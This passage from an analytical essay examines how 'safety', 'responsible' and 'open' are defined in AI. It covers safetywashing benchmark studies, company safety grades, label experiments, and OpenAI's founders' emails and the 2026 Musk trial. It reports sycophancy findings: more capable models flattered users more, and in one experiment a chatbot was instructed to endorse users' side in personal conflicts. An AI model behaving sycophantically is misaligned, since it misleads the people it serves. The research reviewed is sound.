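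Their search method contributed to that result. They searched for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", so a paper on robustness to noise had a good chance of being included. They then kept papers whose stated motivation included a need for safe AI. They left out most preprints and all online forums, where much of the work on existential risk first appears. Papers on this kind of robustness were the most common safety papers in their study, but Silva puts most such work outside safety.

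Silva compared these results with an earlier classification in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), which sorted 6,442 papers from overlapping conferences and used a broader definition of safety that included robustness. The two collections shared 4,317 papers. Of these, Roytburg and Miller classified 2,091 as ethics and 1,882 as safety. Silva agreed on 81% of the ethics papers but only 27% of the safety papers. Any claim that "safety research" has grown or narrowed therefore needs a stated definition, since the choice can remove nearly three-quarters of the papers.

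Roytburg and Miller also found that 83% of co-authorships stayed within either safety or ethics. Groups that seldom work together can easily develop separate senses of a word without planning to. Companies may have more influence than universities over which sense spreads. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 119,845 citations to 1,527 company papers on generative AI, and 78,858 to 3,578 academic ones. If newcomers learn a field's vocabulary from the papers they cite, company usage will spread even if the companies don't intend it to.

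### The safetywashing study of 2024

What a word refers to can also change with the test used to measure it. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether models do better on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) simply because they are more capable.

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary capability benchmarks, such as mathematics problems and medical exam questions, and put all the scores on a common scale.
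2. They calculated the weighted sum of those 12 scores on which the models differed most, a technique called principal component analysis. This single number, the capabilities score, captured about 71% of the variation between models. Llama-3 70B, a large model from Meta, got 4.58, and a very small version of the Chinese model Qwen-1.5 got −7.56.
3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and again by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relation.

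The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. A safety benchmark that correlates that strongly with them is hard to distinguish from another capability benchmark.

| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, for research on supervising very capable AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
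| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | "Alignment", judged by the quality of replies | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | "Alignment", judged by which reply users prefer | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike whatever their age, race or gender | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Withstanding tricks that get round a model's refusals | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless behaviour in text adventure games | −0.50 |
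| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the benchmarks mostly tracked capability. The results for "alignment" matter most for the meaning of that word, because both tests reward replies that people like, and people like competent replies. A developer could therefore raise a model's "alignment" by making it bigger. Where the figures were negative, more capable models flattered users more and knew more about weapons, so capability did not make models safer overall.

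Their clearest case is calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Suppose one model answers 95% of questions correctly and always says it is 95% sure, while another answers 60% correctly and always says it is 60% sure. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, also includes a term for how uncertain the answers are, which in the simplest case is p(1 − p). That term is 0.0475 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, so the more accurate model looks about five times better calibrated. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of about 0.96 with accuracy, while a purer measure of calibration had a correlation of 0.20. A company could report either measure under the same heading.

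Ren and colleagues attribute safetywashing to three processes. In "safety by association", people treat a paper as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher wrote it. In public relations, companies report convenient scores to look responsible, especially when the public or regulators are watching. In grant applications, researchers describe capability work as safety work to please funders. The first process can happen without anyone intending it. The second is strategic redefinition if anyone chose the scores for their effect. The third may or may not be strategic, because funders who prefer a certain description will reward both sincere and cynical applicants for using it.

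The correlations don't distinguish between these processes, since a benchmark that tracks capability will do so whatever its users' motives. Ren and colleagues give the example of BBQ, a two-part test of bias. Its creators clearly presented the second part as a question-answering exercise for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported results on it as a safety measure. Ren and colleagues call this a mistake, and it may have been one. Better evidence of strategy would be a company regularly publishing the scores that rise with capability and omitting those that get worse, such as sycophancy.

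A high correlation also doesn't prove that a benchmark has nothing to do with safety. Better headlights make a car both safer and more useful, and a model that gives fewer wrong drug doses is safer even if it improved only because it got bigger. Ren and colleagues accept that such properties may be desirable, but think safety researchers should work on problems that bigger models won't solve. That is sensible advice about where to spend money. But they also define AI safety for research purposes as goals that are "empirically separable" from general capability, a condition that the safety-science definition doesn't include. They are therefore proposing their own redefinition of "safety" while criticising another, though they do it openly and give reasons.

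### Newer benchmarks

The models in that study are now old, and developers have since turned to agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for agents. They found that the link between safety scores and capability depends on how one scores the same answers. On R-Judge, where a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe, the headline score correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly identified as harmless correlated at only 0.16.

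Another defect of the headline score is that a program that labels every record "unsafe" gets 0.69, higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models. The score combines how many unsafe records a model catches with how often its alarms are right. This program catches every unsafe record, and its alarms are right about 53% of the time, the share of records that are unsafe.

Safety rankings also differed between benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came first of 18 on AgentHarm, which measures how little of a harmful task a model completes. The score doesn't depend on whether the model refused, so an agent that tries and fails looks as safe as one that declines. The same model came last on harmless records, wrongly flagging 96% of them. A company that wanted to advertise the safest agent could choose among several rankings, and even a sincere one that used only one benchmark would adopt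 that benchmark's idea of safety, perhaps without noticing.

Wang and colleagues also give a reason for caution about all such correlations, including those from 2024. They saw a strong trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm with seven models (−0.64), but it disappeared with 18 (0.02).

Other recent work suggests that better statistics won't be enough. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than the much older GPT-2 merely because it can help design a weapon. Whether it is less safe depends on whether "safe" describes the model alone or the model with its safeguards and users. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and found that few of them weight harms by severity. Test T in the release argument also lacked this weighting.

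### Conduct under an approving name

A well-known study of the chemical industry tested whether organisations live up to an approving name. In the late 1980s, after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people, the industry's American trade association set up a programme called Responsible Care, whose members promised to improve their environmental and safety records. The study, published in 2000 by the business scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox, compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that American law requires factories to report. The members improved more slowly than the non-members. The programme had no explicit penalties at the time for members that fell short, and King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without them.

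Their design is strong because it has a comparison group and uses a measure that the programme didn't control. It can show that the word "responsible" no longer matched companies' conduct, but not that anyone intended this. The founders may have been sincere, and companies with poor records may have joined because the name shielded them from criticism.

Studies that score AI companies on their promises are less informative, partly because it is harder to determine what was promised. In 2023, 15 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to ensure products are safe before release. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) explains that the first version of the commitments covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier. A company could therefore release a model slightly weaker than the best one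 on the market without testing it and still keep its commitment. Anyone scoring that promise has to decide whether to grade companies on its literal terms or on what the public probably took it to mean.

The Future of Life Institute avoids this problem by grading companies against its own criteria. In the edition Fortune (2025) covered in December 2025, all eight companies got Ds and Fs for "existential safety", their plans for controlling the very powerful systems many of them hope to build. The reviewers relied on public material and survey answers from five of the eight. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that the index graded nine companies on 37 indicators and that Anthropic got the best grade, a C+.

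These grades measure conduct against one organisation's idea of safety. The institute campaigns on extreme risks, and an organisation concerned mainly with discrimination would choose other indicators and might rank the companies differently. The index also has no comparison group like King and Lenox's non-members, so it can't show whether publishing safety policies makes companies behave better or worse.

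Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the reviewers' judgment that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". The changes were deliberate, since somebody at each company must have drafted and approved the new wording. But when four rivals loosen similar promises, a shared pressure such as competition is a more likely cause than four separate schemes to exploit the word "safety". Each company may have been afraid to keep a promise that the others had dropped.

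## Experiments on approving labels

Stevenson's theory depends on the claim that an approving word raises listeners' opinion of whatever it describes, even after the word's descriptive meaning has changed. An experimenter can test this by giving two groups the same description with one word changed and comparing their reactions, whereas word counts record only what speakers do. The closest experiments on AI have produced small or mixed effects. A label probably matters most when people know little else about the thing it describes.

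### "Trustworthy" and "reliable" cars

In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) asked 478 people to imagine a car whose AI changed their route, parked for them or steered round an obstacle. One group read that the AI was "trustworthy" and the other that it was "reliable". After each story, people rated how accountable and how blameworthy the AI was, and how confident they would feel driving or learning to drive with it. The two groups' average answers never differed by more than 0.08 on a five-point scale.

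Eight more questions were about automotive AI in general. The "trustworthy" group agreed more strongly that it would be easy to learn to use and that it cares about people's well-being (a rating of benevolence). The groups didn't differ reliably in how useful they found it, whether they intended to use it, or even how much they trusted it.

That makes 13 comparisons, and Dorsch and Deroy don't mention correcting for the number. If a label had no effect, 13 independent tests at the usual 5% level would have about a 49% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the limit to 0.0038. The result for benevolence (p = 0.003) is just below that limit, and the result for ease of use (p = 0.048) is far above it.

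The benevolence result has another problem, because the groups also read different definitions. The first group read that trustworthy AI should do the right thing for the right ethical reasons and "care about ethical norms". The other group read that reliable AI should be effective and consistent. As an attention check, each group then picked out the statements that matched its definition. So people who had just read that trustworthy AI cares about ethics were more likely to say that automotive AI does. Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge that the definition may explain this. Because the experiment changed the label and the definition together, it can't show the effect of the label alone.

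The experiment also compared two approving labels and had no third group that read about plain "AI", so we can't tell whether both labels raised people's opinion equally or neither did.

### Seals and certificates

Studies of trust labels for AI have had mixed results. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which such labels increased users' trust and another, led by its co-author Magdalena Wischnewski, that found no evidence of an increase. Results were also mixed in earlier research on online shopping, where one team found no effect of seals on trust in 2008 but a strong effect some years later. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) suggests that the shoppers in the 2008 study may not have known what the seal meant.

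One proposed explanation is a "trust tipping point". *Formal verification for robo-advisors* describes this as a level of perceived trustworthiness below which a label raises trust in a system and above which it adds nothing. Fischer and colleagues instead say that labels work best on moderately trustworthy systems and lose their effect at both extremes. A company with a poor reputation would therefore gain the most from calling its product "safe" under the first version, but little under the second.

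Even a clear positive result would reveal little about persuasive definition, because a certificate indicates that somebody has checked the product, and it is reasonable to trust a checked product more. Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, about prototype labels modelled on the European Union's energy ratings. One interviewee compared the label to something on a washing machine in a shop and called it consumer-friendly, "if what it says is true". The interviewees' trust depended heavily on who had issued the label, though they disagreed about whether companies should certify themselves. A company that names its own policy "responsible" is doing something like certifying itself, but without a stated test.

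### Changing only the name

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, separated wording from content more cleanly. In their first experiment, each of 397 people saw one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "artificial intelligence", "robot" or "computer program", and almost no other information about what they were rating. They rated how complex, familiar and controllable it was, among other properties, and how well it would do 13 tasks compared with a human.

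In the second experiment, 622 people read about a worker called Chris. A system either gave him a machine part to check or judged his performance from recordings of his calls with customers. Descriptions of the same task differed only in the name of the system, which one version replaced with "a manager". The name affected how people evaluated the system, including how much they trusted it, and Langer and colleagues warn that people could therefore choose terms strategically.

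Still, people may reasonably imagine a more powerful machine when they hear "artificial intelligence" than when they hear "computer program". The name could therefore have changed trust by changing what people believed about the system, even if its approving force had no effect.

Wording had much less effect in a more recent experiment. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Half read versions that treated AI as human-like, for example by referring to how models "think", and half read versions that referred to "mechanisms" instead. They answered questions before and after reading, including how far testing can prevent harm from AI. The human-like wording had little or no effect on their views. Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe,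 and their views did shift, so a single session was long enough for a text to change people's views.

The two sets of results are compatible if a name matters less when people have more information. Langer and colleagues gave people a term or a short paragraph, while Hou and colleagues gave them several pages. Human-like wording isn't quite praise either, so the comparison is loose. Someone who reads only the title "Responsible Scaling Policy" is more like Langer's participants, and someone who reads all of version 3.0 is more like Hou's. However, Hou and colleagues acknowledge that small effects might build up through repeated exposure.

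Research on euphemism supports this explanation. In *Controlling the narrative*, Walker, Turpin and colleagues asked 1,906 Americans to judge actions described in agreeable or disagreeable terms, such as "enhanced interrogation" or "torture". People judged the actions more favourably when the terms were agreeable. The effect shrank but did not disappear when the description left less doubt about what had happened. No other study seems to have come closer to varying both a label and the clarity of its content.

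Other experiments found effects in the same direction. *Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments* (2024) reports that, across studies with 3,081 people, softer names made bribery and fraud seem less serious. *'Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool'* tested the language of corporate social responsibility and found that euphemisms made unethical practices more acceptable and also made ethical ones look better. In *Swearing, Euphemisms, and Linguistic Relativity*, people responded differently to swear words and to substitutes that the researchers had defined as equivalent, so emotional force may attach to the form of a word.

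These results show that a word can affect judgment while the facts stay the same, whether approval is part of the word's meaning or only associated with it. But a euphemism changes the word used for an act. A persuasive definition keeps a word that people already admire and changes its meaning, which none of these experiments did.

### Warnings on a flattering chatbot

A label can also change what people say about a product without changing how the product affects them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. Some saw no label, while others saw a banner throughout the conversation. The mildest banner, which only identified the chatbot as AI, made no detectable difference. A stronger one warned that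 the chatbot might agree with users "even when you are wrong", and the strongest added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The table gives the effects of the two stronger warnings in standard deviations, compared with no label. An effect of 0.18 is small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the warning would have the lower trust about 55% of the time.

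| What people reported | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

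Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the warnings changed people's perception of the chatbot but not its influence over them. The evidence that its influence didn't change is weaker than their paper's title suggests. The effect on people's belief that they were in the right (−0.09) is nearly as large as the effect on perceived objectivity (−0.11), but only the second is statistically significant. The researchers also decided in advance that they would conclude a warning made no meaningful difference only if the 95% confidence interval excluded an improvement of 0.15. For belief in being right, the intervals for the two stronger warnings extend to improvements of 0.19 and 0.20, so neither meets this requirement. The strongest warning does meet it for willingness to repair the conflict.

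The study also did not measure what people did afterwards. They rated statements such as "I should apologize for what happened", and some who agreed may never have apologised. Detecting a change in behaviour would require a record of who apologised or who went back to the chatbot.

The distinction between attitudes and behavior also matters for approving labels. If the label "responsible" raises a company's rating in a survey but no regulator, buyer or employee acts differently, the redefinition has gained the company little. A label could also change behavior without changing attitudes. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* raises this possibility for verification in its subtitle, which suggests it may be "irrelevant for subjective end-user trust, yet decisive for investment behavior". A survey of trust would miss that effect.

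Announcing a redefinition might have a similarly limited effect. Readers who learn that "safe" means "passed test T" might think less of the company but rely on its model as much as before.

### "Drink responsibly"

Brewers used "responsible" without defining it long before AI companies did. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University reviewed 1,795 alcohol advertisements in American magazines from 2008 to 2010 and found that 87% had a message about responsibility, but none of the messages gave specifics (*They Say Drink Responsibly But What Does It Mean*, 2014).

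Communication scholars call this strategic ambiguity. An organisation words a message so that different audiences interpret it differently but all think well of the organisation. In *Are "Drink Responsibly" Alcohol Campaigns Strategically Ambiguous?* (2006), Smith, Atkin and Roznowski showed two brewers' television ads to 326 teenagers and young adults in Michigan. Anheuser-Busch's slogan was "Know When to Say When", so the researchers asked how many cans of beer a 150-pound adult could drink before they should stop. Of those who saw its ads, 24% said one or two, 29% said three, 28% said four or five, and 10% said six or more.

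Opinions of the brewers were more uniform. After watching, 39% of viewers felt more favourable toward Coors and 9% less favourable, while for Anheuser-Busch the figures were 25% and 10%. More than 90% thought that each company wanted to improve its image. Seeing the purpose of a message evidently doesn't stop people from approving of the sender, which is a problem for Walton's view that persuasive definitions are harmless when their purpose is plain. But Smith and colleagues had no comparison group, so an ordinary beer commercial might have improved opinions just as much.

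Roznowski (2002), in *An Investigation of Differences in Student Interpretations*, included such a group. She randomly gave 283 students either a print advertisement about moderation or an ordinary one for the same drink brand. Those who saw the moderation advertisements rated the company as more credible by about 0.6 standard deviations, several times the size of the effects in the chatbot study. Their opinion of the brand was not reliably higher, so the advertisements seem to have helped the company's image more than the brand's.

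Roznowski also reports that the moderation advertisements produced more varied interpretations on 15 of 17 questions. That overstates the result, because she counted a difference as significant whenever the answers to the moderation advertisements varied more at all, which would happen by chance about half the time. With about 140 people in each group, the variance needs to be about 1.32 times as large to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only seven of the 17 questions meet that threshold. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the word "responsibly", since the ordinary advertisements told people to drink responsibly too, in smaller print.

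In the Australian study *Should I drink responsibly, safely or properly?*, Jones, Hall and Kypri (2017) asked 180 people in shopping districts what various slogans meant. One was again "Know when to say when", this time from a state government. 60% said it was about knowing your limits, and no other interpretation got more than 6%. People disagreed more about the alcohol industry's "Drinking: Do it properly". Given a list of possible meanings for "properly", 52% chose knowing your limits, 24% looking cool and 16% staying sober.

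"Know when to say when" looks clear in one study and ambiguous in the other. The studies come from different countries and years, but the difference in their questions probably matters more. People agree on a paraphrase, "know your limits", but disagree when asked for a number. "Safe" has the same problem when people are asked how much risk is acceptable. A survey that asked only what "responsible AI" means might therefore find agreement that disappears when people have to decide whether to release a particular model.

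### The missing experiment

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have swapped "AI safety", "AI security" and "responsible AI" in otherwise identical questions, though a polling firm or a company may have run one privately. The closest is *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which used a conjoint experiment, a method that shows people invented policies differing in several features and estimates how much each feature matters to them. In all seven countries, people preferred regulation aimed at safety to regulation aimed at innovation. The experiment didn't vary the word "safety", so its results can't distinguish people who wanted less harm from people who liked the word.

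A poll that swapped one term for another would be cheap and worth running. It would show which term people like best, but it wouldn't separate the effect of the label from that of the content, because a respondent who prefers "AI security" may be thinking of hackers. To test a persuasive definition directly, researchers would have to vary both the label and the content, then tell respondents what had changed.

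1. Everyone reads an invented AI company's promise to pause whenever its safeguards fall behind. Half see it under the name "Responsible Release Policy" and half under "Release Policy".
2. A week later, everyone reads a new version under the same name as before. For half of each group the promise is the same. For the other half, the company now promises to pause only if no competitor is close behind. People rate the policy from 0 to 100.
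3. The researchers show the old and new versions side by side, with any changes marked, and ask for the rating again.
4. A month later, they ask once more without showing the text.

Suppose that the second step gave these average ratings (the figures are invented):

| Name | Promise unchanged | Promise weakened |
|---|---|---|
| "Responsible Release Policy" | 75 | 70 |
| "Release Policy" | 65 | 50 |

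When the company's promise stays the same, the approving name raises approval by 10 points, which is only the name's ordinary appeal. The evidence for persuasive definition is that weakening the promise lowers approval by 15 points under the plain name but only 5 under the approving one, so the approving name prevents 10 points of disapproval.

The third step tests whether that protection survives disclosure. If the people who saw the weakened "Responsible Release Policy" drop from 70 to 60 and the plain-name group stays at 50, both groups have lost 15 points in total and the protection has gone. That would fit Stevenson's later view that people can easily subtract what a definition adds. If the first group's rating stays near 70, its approval has survived disclosure, as we would expect from Cappelen's account of lexical effects. The fourth step would show whether people who had corrected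 their opinion return to the old one once they remember only the name.

Careless reading could produce the same pattern, so before the reveal the researchers should ask participants what the company would now do if a rival with poor safeguards were close behind. A participant who answers "pause" has missed the change, and her approval rests on a factual mistake. One who knows that the company may continue, and still calls the policy responsible, has transferred her approval to the new content, as Stevenson described.

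The experiment would need roughly 5,600 people, though measuring everyone's opinion at the start would reduce that number. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 700 people per group to detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between two groups. Detecting a difference of that size between two losses takes about twice as many per group.

An experiment on these labels should also record a decision that requires participants to give something up. They could, for example, receive a small bonus and choose how much of it to spend on an outside inspection of the company. Most existing studies used students or paid online participants, who don't buy AI for governments or write rules for it. Testing Khlaaf and West's worry about military officials would require recruiting procurement officers and asking them to accept or reject a bid.

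## Private records and insiders' accounts of intent

Companies seldom release the private records that might show why they changed a word. OpenAI is an exception because Elon Musk, a co-founder who left in 2018 and later started the rival company xAI, sued it in 2024. OpenAI published some of the founders' emails to defend itself, and others became public through the court. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these emails, and the most revealing exchange concerns the word "open".

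### The "open" in OpenAI

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, an unnamed correspondent warned Musk that the open-source approach to AI he and his colleagues had been praising in interviews might make the world less safe. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Ilya Sutskever replied within the hour. He reasoned that AI might become far more capable very suddenly, and that a safe system might be harder to build than an unsafe one. If so, open-sourcing everything would help any unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build an unsafe system.

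He therefore argued that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. "The Open in openAI means that everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI", he wrote, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

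OpenAI (2024) published the exchange to show that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". The quotation in the post's text stops just before the remark about recruitment, though OpenAI also released the email itself, and VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* quoted the remark in full.

Sutskever's explanation looks like a persuasive definition. People in software already admired "open", which they usually took to mean that anyone could inspect and reuse the work. He kept the word but gave it a meaning OpenAI could satisfy while keeping its research secret. However, he may not have been changing what the founders meant by it, because they had planned to hold some things back before they chose the name. The last row of the table comes from the 2026 trial, as KTVU's *Live updates* recorded it.

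| Date | Source | What OpenAI would share | Reason for holding anything back |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | Sam Altman to Musk | Some work, after an "ongoing conversation" about which | None given |
| November 2015 | Altman's plan for the bylaws | Dangerous technology only with the board's consent | Humanity's safety |
| January 2016 | Sutskever to Musk | Everything for now, and later only the benefits | Someone might build unsafe AI |
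| March 2016 | Greg Brockman's draft reply to a WIRED fact-checker | Research in the short term, and the benefits always | The technology might be dangerous |
| April 2018 | Draft of OpenAI's Charter | Most research, but less in future | Safety and security |
| 2022 | Amended certificate, as Altman explained it | No stated commitment to open source | To avoid speeding up competitors |

OpenAI eventually told the public that it would share less, but the recruitment motive appears only in Sutskever's email. He gives recruitment as his reason for sharing research, not for redefining "open". Publishing research attracts scientists who want to publish their own, and there is nothing underhand in recruiting them that way. It would have been unfair to recruits who thought the sharing would last, but the email doesn't show what OpenAI told them.

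The case is only indirect evidence about "safety". Departures from the familiar software meaning of "open" are easy to see, but "AI safety" never had one settled meaning. Sutskever also wanted less openness because he thought openness could be dangerous. He gave that reason in private, which suggests that his concern about safety was not just publicity. But he was writing to OpenAI's main funder, who had his own fears about AI, so he had an incentive to emphasize safety even in private.

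### How the founders worded the mission

OpenAI's founders discussed what their public wording would gain them. In November 2015 Brockman sent Musk a draft of the launch announcement and wrote that it mainly had to appeal to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire". Musk wanted it to appeal more to the general public, because he saw value in having "the public root for us to succeed". Two weeks later he sent Altman a new opening and wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent.

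Musk's opening paragraph and Altman's revision both emphasize benefiting humanity and not needing to make money, and neither mentions safety. Yet in June Altman had told Musk privately that safety "should be a first-class requirement". If the founders had valued "safety" mainly for the approval it brought, they would probably have put it in the paragraph they expected everyone to read. But the word may not have attracted the researchers they wanted, many of whom dismissed worries about safety at the time.

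Altman did carefully plan one public statement about safety. He had a letter on AI regulation ready, but proposed to release it only after OpenAI was under way, and to say then that he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. He was managing how the letter would appear to the public, although it could have been sincere.

In a later email to Musk, on 31 January 2018, Brockman came closer to discussing the approval that the word "safety" carries. He wrote that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground". To keep it, he argued, OpenAI had to try to remain a non-profit and put more effort into safety, "rather than the fig leaf you've noted in other institutions". He also wanted OpenAI to "be perceived" as providing a public good.

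Brockman saw a reputation for safety as an asset, but he proposed to keep it by doing more safety work, not by changing what counted as safety. He also gave a reason unrelated to reputation, writing that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". The email is therefore evidence of mixed motives in 2018, but not of how the company used the word "safety" after ChatGPT's commercial success.

### The trial of 2026

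Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. He accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich themselves. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised it would stay a non-profit forever and that Musk had wanted a for-profit company under his own control. In an earlier motion, OpenAI (2025) also argued that there was "no actionable misrepresentation".

The two sides worded the mission differently. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes the judge's summary of the two terms Musk said he had attached to his donations: OpenAI would be open source and remain a non-profit. Neither term mentions safety. In court, however, his lawyer told Brockman that the mission was "to develop safe AI for the benefit of humanity".

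OpenAI prefers its Charter's sentence, which doesn't contain the word "safe". But in a March 2024 post, the company said that ensuring AGI benefits everyone "means both building safe and beneficial AGI" and spreading the benefits widely. OpenAI deleted "safe" from its tax return for the same year, and the post helps in interpreting that change because it shows that the company, at least when answering Musk, maintained that the shorter sentence still included safety.

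"Charity" also became a disputed word. Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026) notes that the word is absent from the 2015 launch announcement, though Musk used it repeatedly on the stand. Altman didn't reject the label and testified that OpenAI had created one of the largest charities in the world. For Musk the word implied a promise that no individual would profit, while Altman pointed to the foundation's size and work.

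Former and current insiders disagreed about safety. Rosie Campbell worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI from 2021 until the company disbanded her team in 2024. She testified that people had commonly talked about AGI and safety when she joined, but that OpenAI had since become more focused on products, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Under cross-examination, she conceded that significant funding had probably been necessary.

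Zico Kolter, a computer scientist on OpenAI's board, testified that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety. KTVU reports that he said about 200 people worked on safety, in teams that handled areas such as guardrails, model policy and investigations. He gave safety training and monitoring after release as examples of safeguards.

Both witnesses could be right, because they were describing different work. Campbell was talking about preparing for AGI, and Kolter mostly about controlling how current products behave. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half the staff who focused on long-term risks had left by August 2024 (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). A company can lose those people, hire a larger number to work on guardrails, and truthfully report that its safety staff has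 grown. Those staffing changes would change what "safety" means inside the company, even if nobody redefined it.

Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) describes how Musk also presented himself as a champion of safety. But under questioning he admitted that for-profit AI companies, including his own company, xAI, create a safety risk. Brockman testified that when Musk left OpenAI in 2018, Musk said he wouldn't work on safety, because catching up with Google mattered more. By Brockman's account, Musk told the staff, "If the sheep are dictating safety and the wolves are not, there's no purpose." Josh Achiam, another OpenAI employee, recalled that Musk called him a jackass when he said Musk's plan to race toward AGI was unsafe.

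The court never decided which side had been faithful to the mission, because the jury found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late and the judge accepted its verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She had already kept the dangers of AI out of the case, telling the parties, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (Fortune, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*, 2026).

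### What a lawsuit's records leave out

Lawyers look for damaging messages, so the messages that reach the public aren't a fair sample. If a company's staff wrote 100,000 emails about its mission and one in a thousand was cynical, a lawyer could still show a jury 100 cynical emails.

Both sides in this case also quoted selectively. Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman's diary for November 2017, where he wrote that the "conclusion is we truly want" a for-profit company. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* prints fuller notes of the discussion, in which Altman suggested telling Musk that it was fine if he wanted to work inside Tesla. OpenAI was right that the context mattered, but it had made a similar cut when it left out Sutskever's remark about recruitment.

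Other relevant conversations may have left no record. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that he would rather not put his thoughts on fundraising and hardware in an email. If the founders avoided email on those subjects, the lack of a message about exploiting the word "safety" is only weak evidence that nobody discussed it.

The witnesses also had money at stake. Musk owns a competitor, Brockman's share of OpenAI could be worth more than $30 billion, and Achiam put his own at more than $50 million. These interests don't make their testimony false, but they are a reason to give more weight to the emails, which predate the dispute.

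Even an honest email shows only what its writer thought. Sutskever mentioned recruitment, but we don't know whether Altman or Brockman had it in mind. Musk's "Yup" might have meant that he accepted every clause or just the general idea. Attributing a motive to OpenAI as a whole would require evidence, such as minutes or a series of drafts, that the people who made the decision shared it.

### An instruction to drop the words

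A government agency left clearer evidence of planning. In March 2025, three months before the US AI Safety Institute was renamed, WIRED reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had sent new instructions to the institute's research partners. According to the story, as reproduced in EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and asked them instead to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The new agreement also no longer mentioned developing tools to trace where content came from or to label synthetic content.

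This change was deliberate, because three related phrases don't disappear from an agreement through gradual drift. NIST dropped the word "safety" rather than redefining it, so this wasn't a persuasive definition of that word. The treatment of "bias" comes closer to one. People who work on AI fairness use "bias" mainly for discrimination, and NIST kept the disapproving word while directing attention to political slant. But the adjective "ideological" makes this change in meaning fairly plain.

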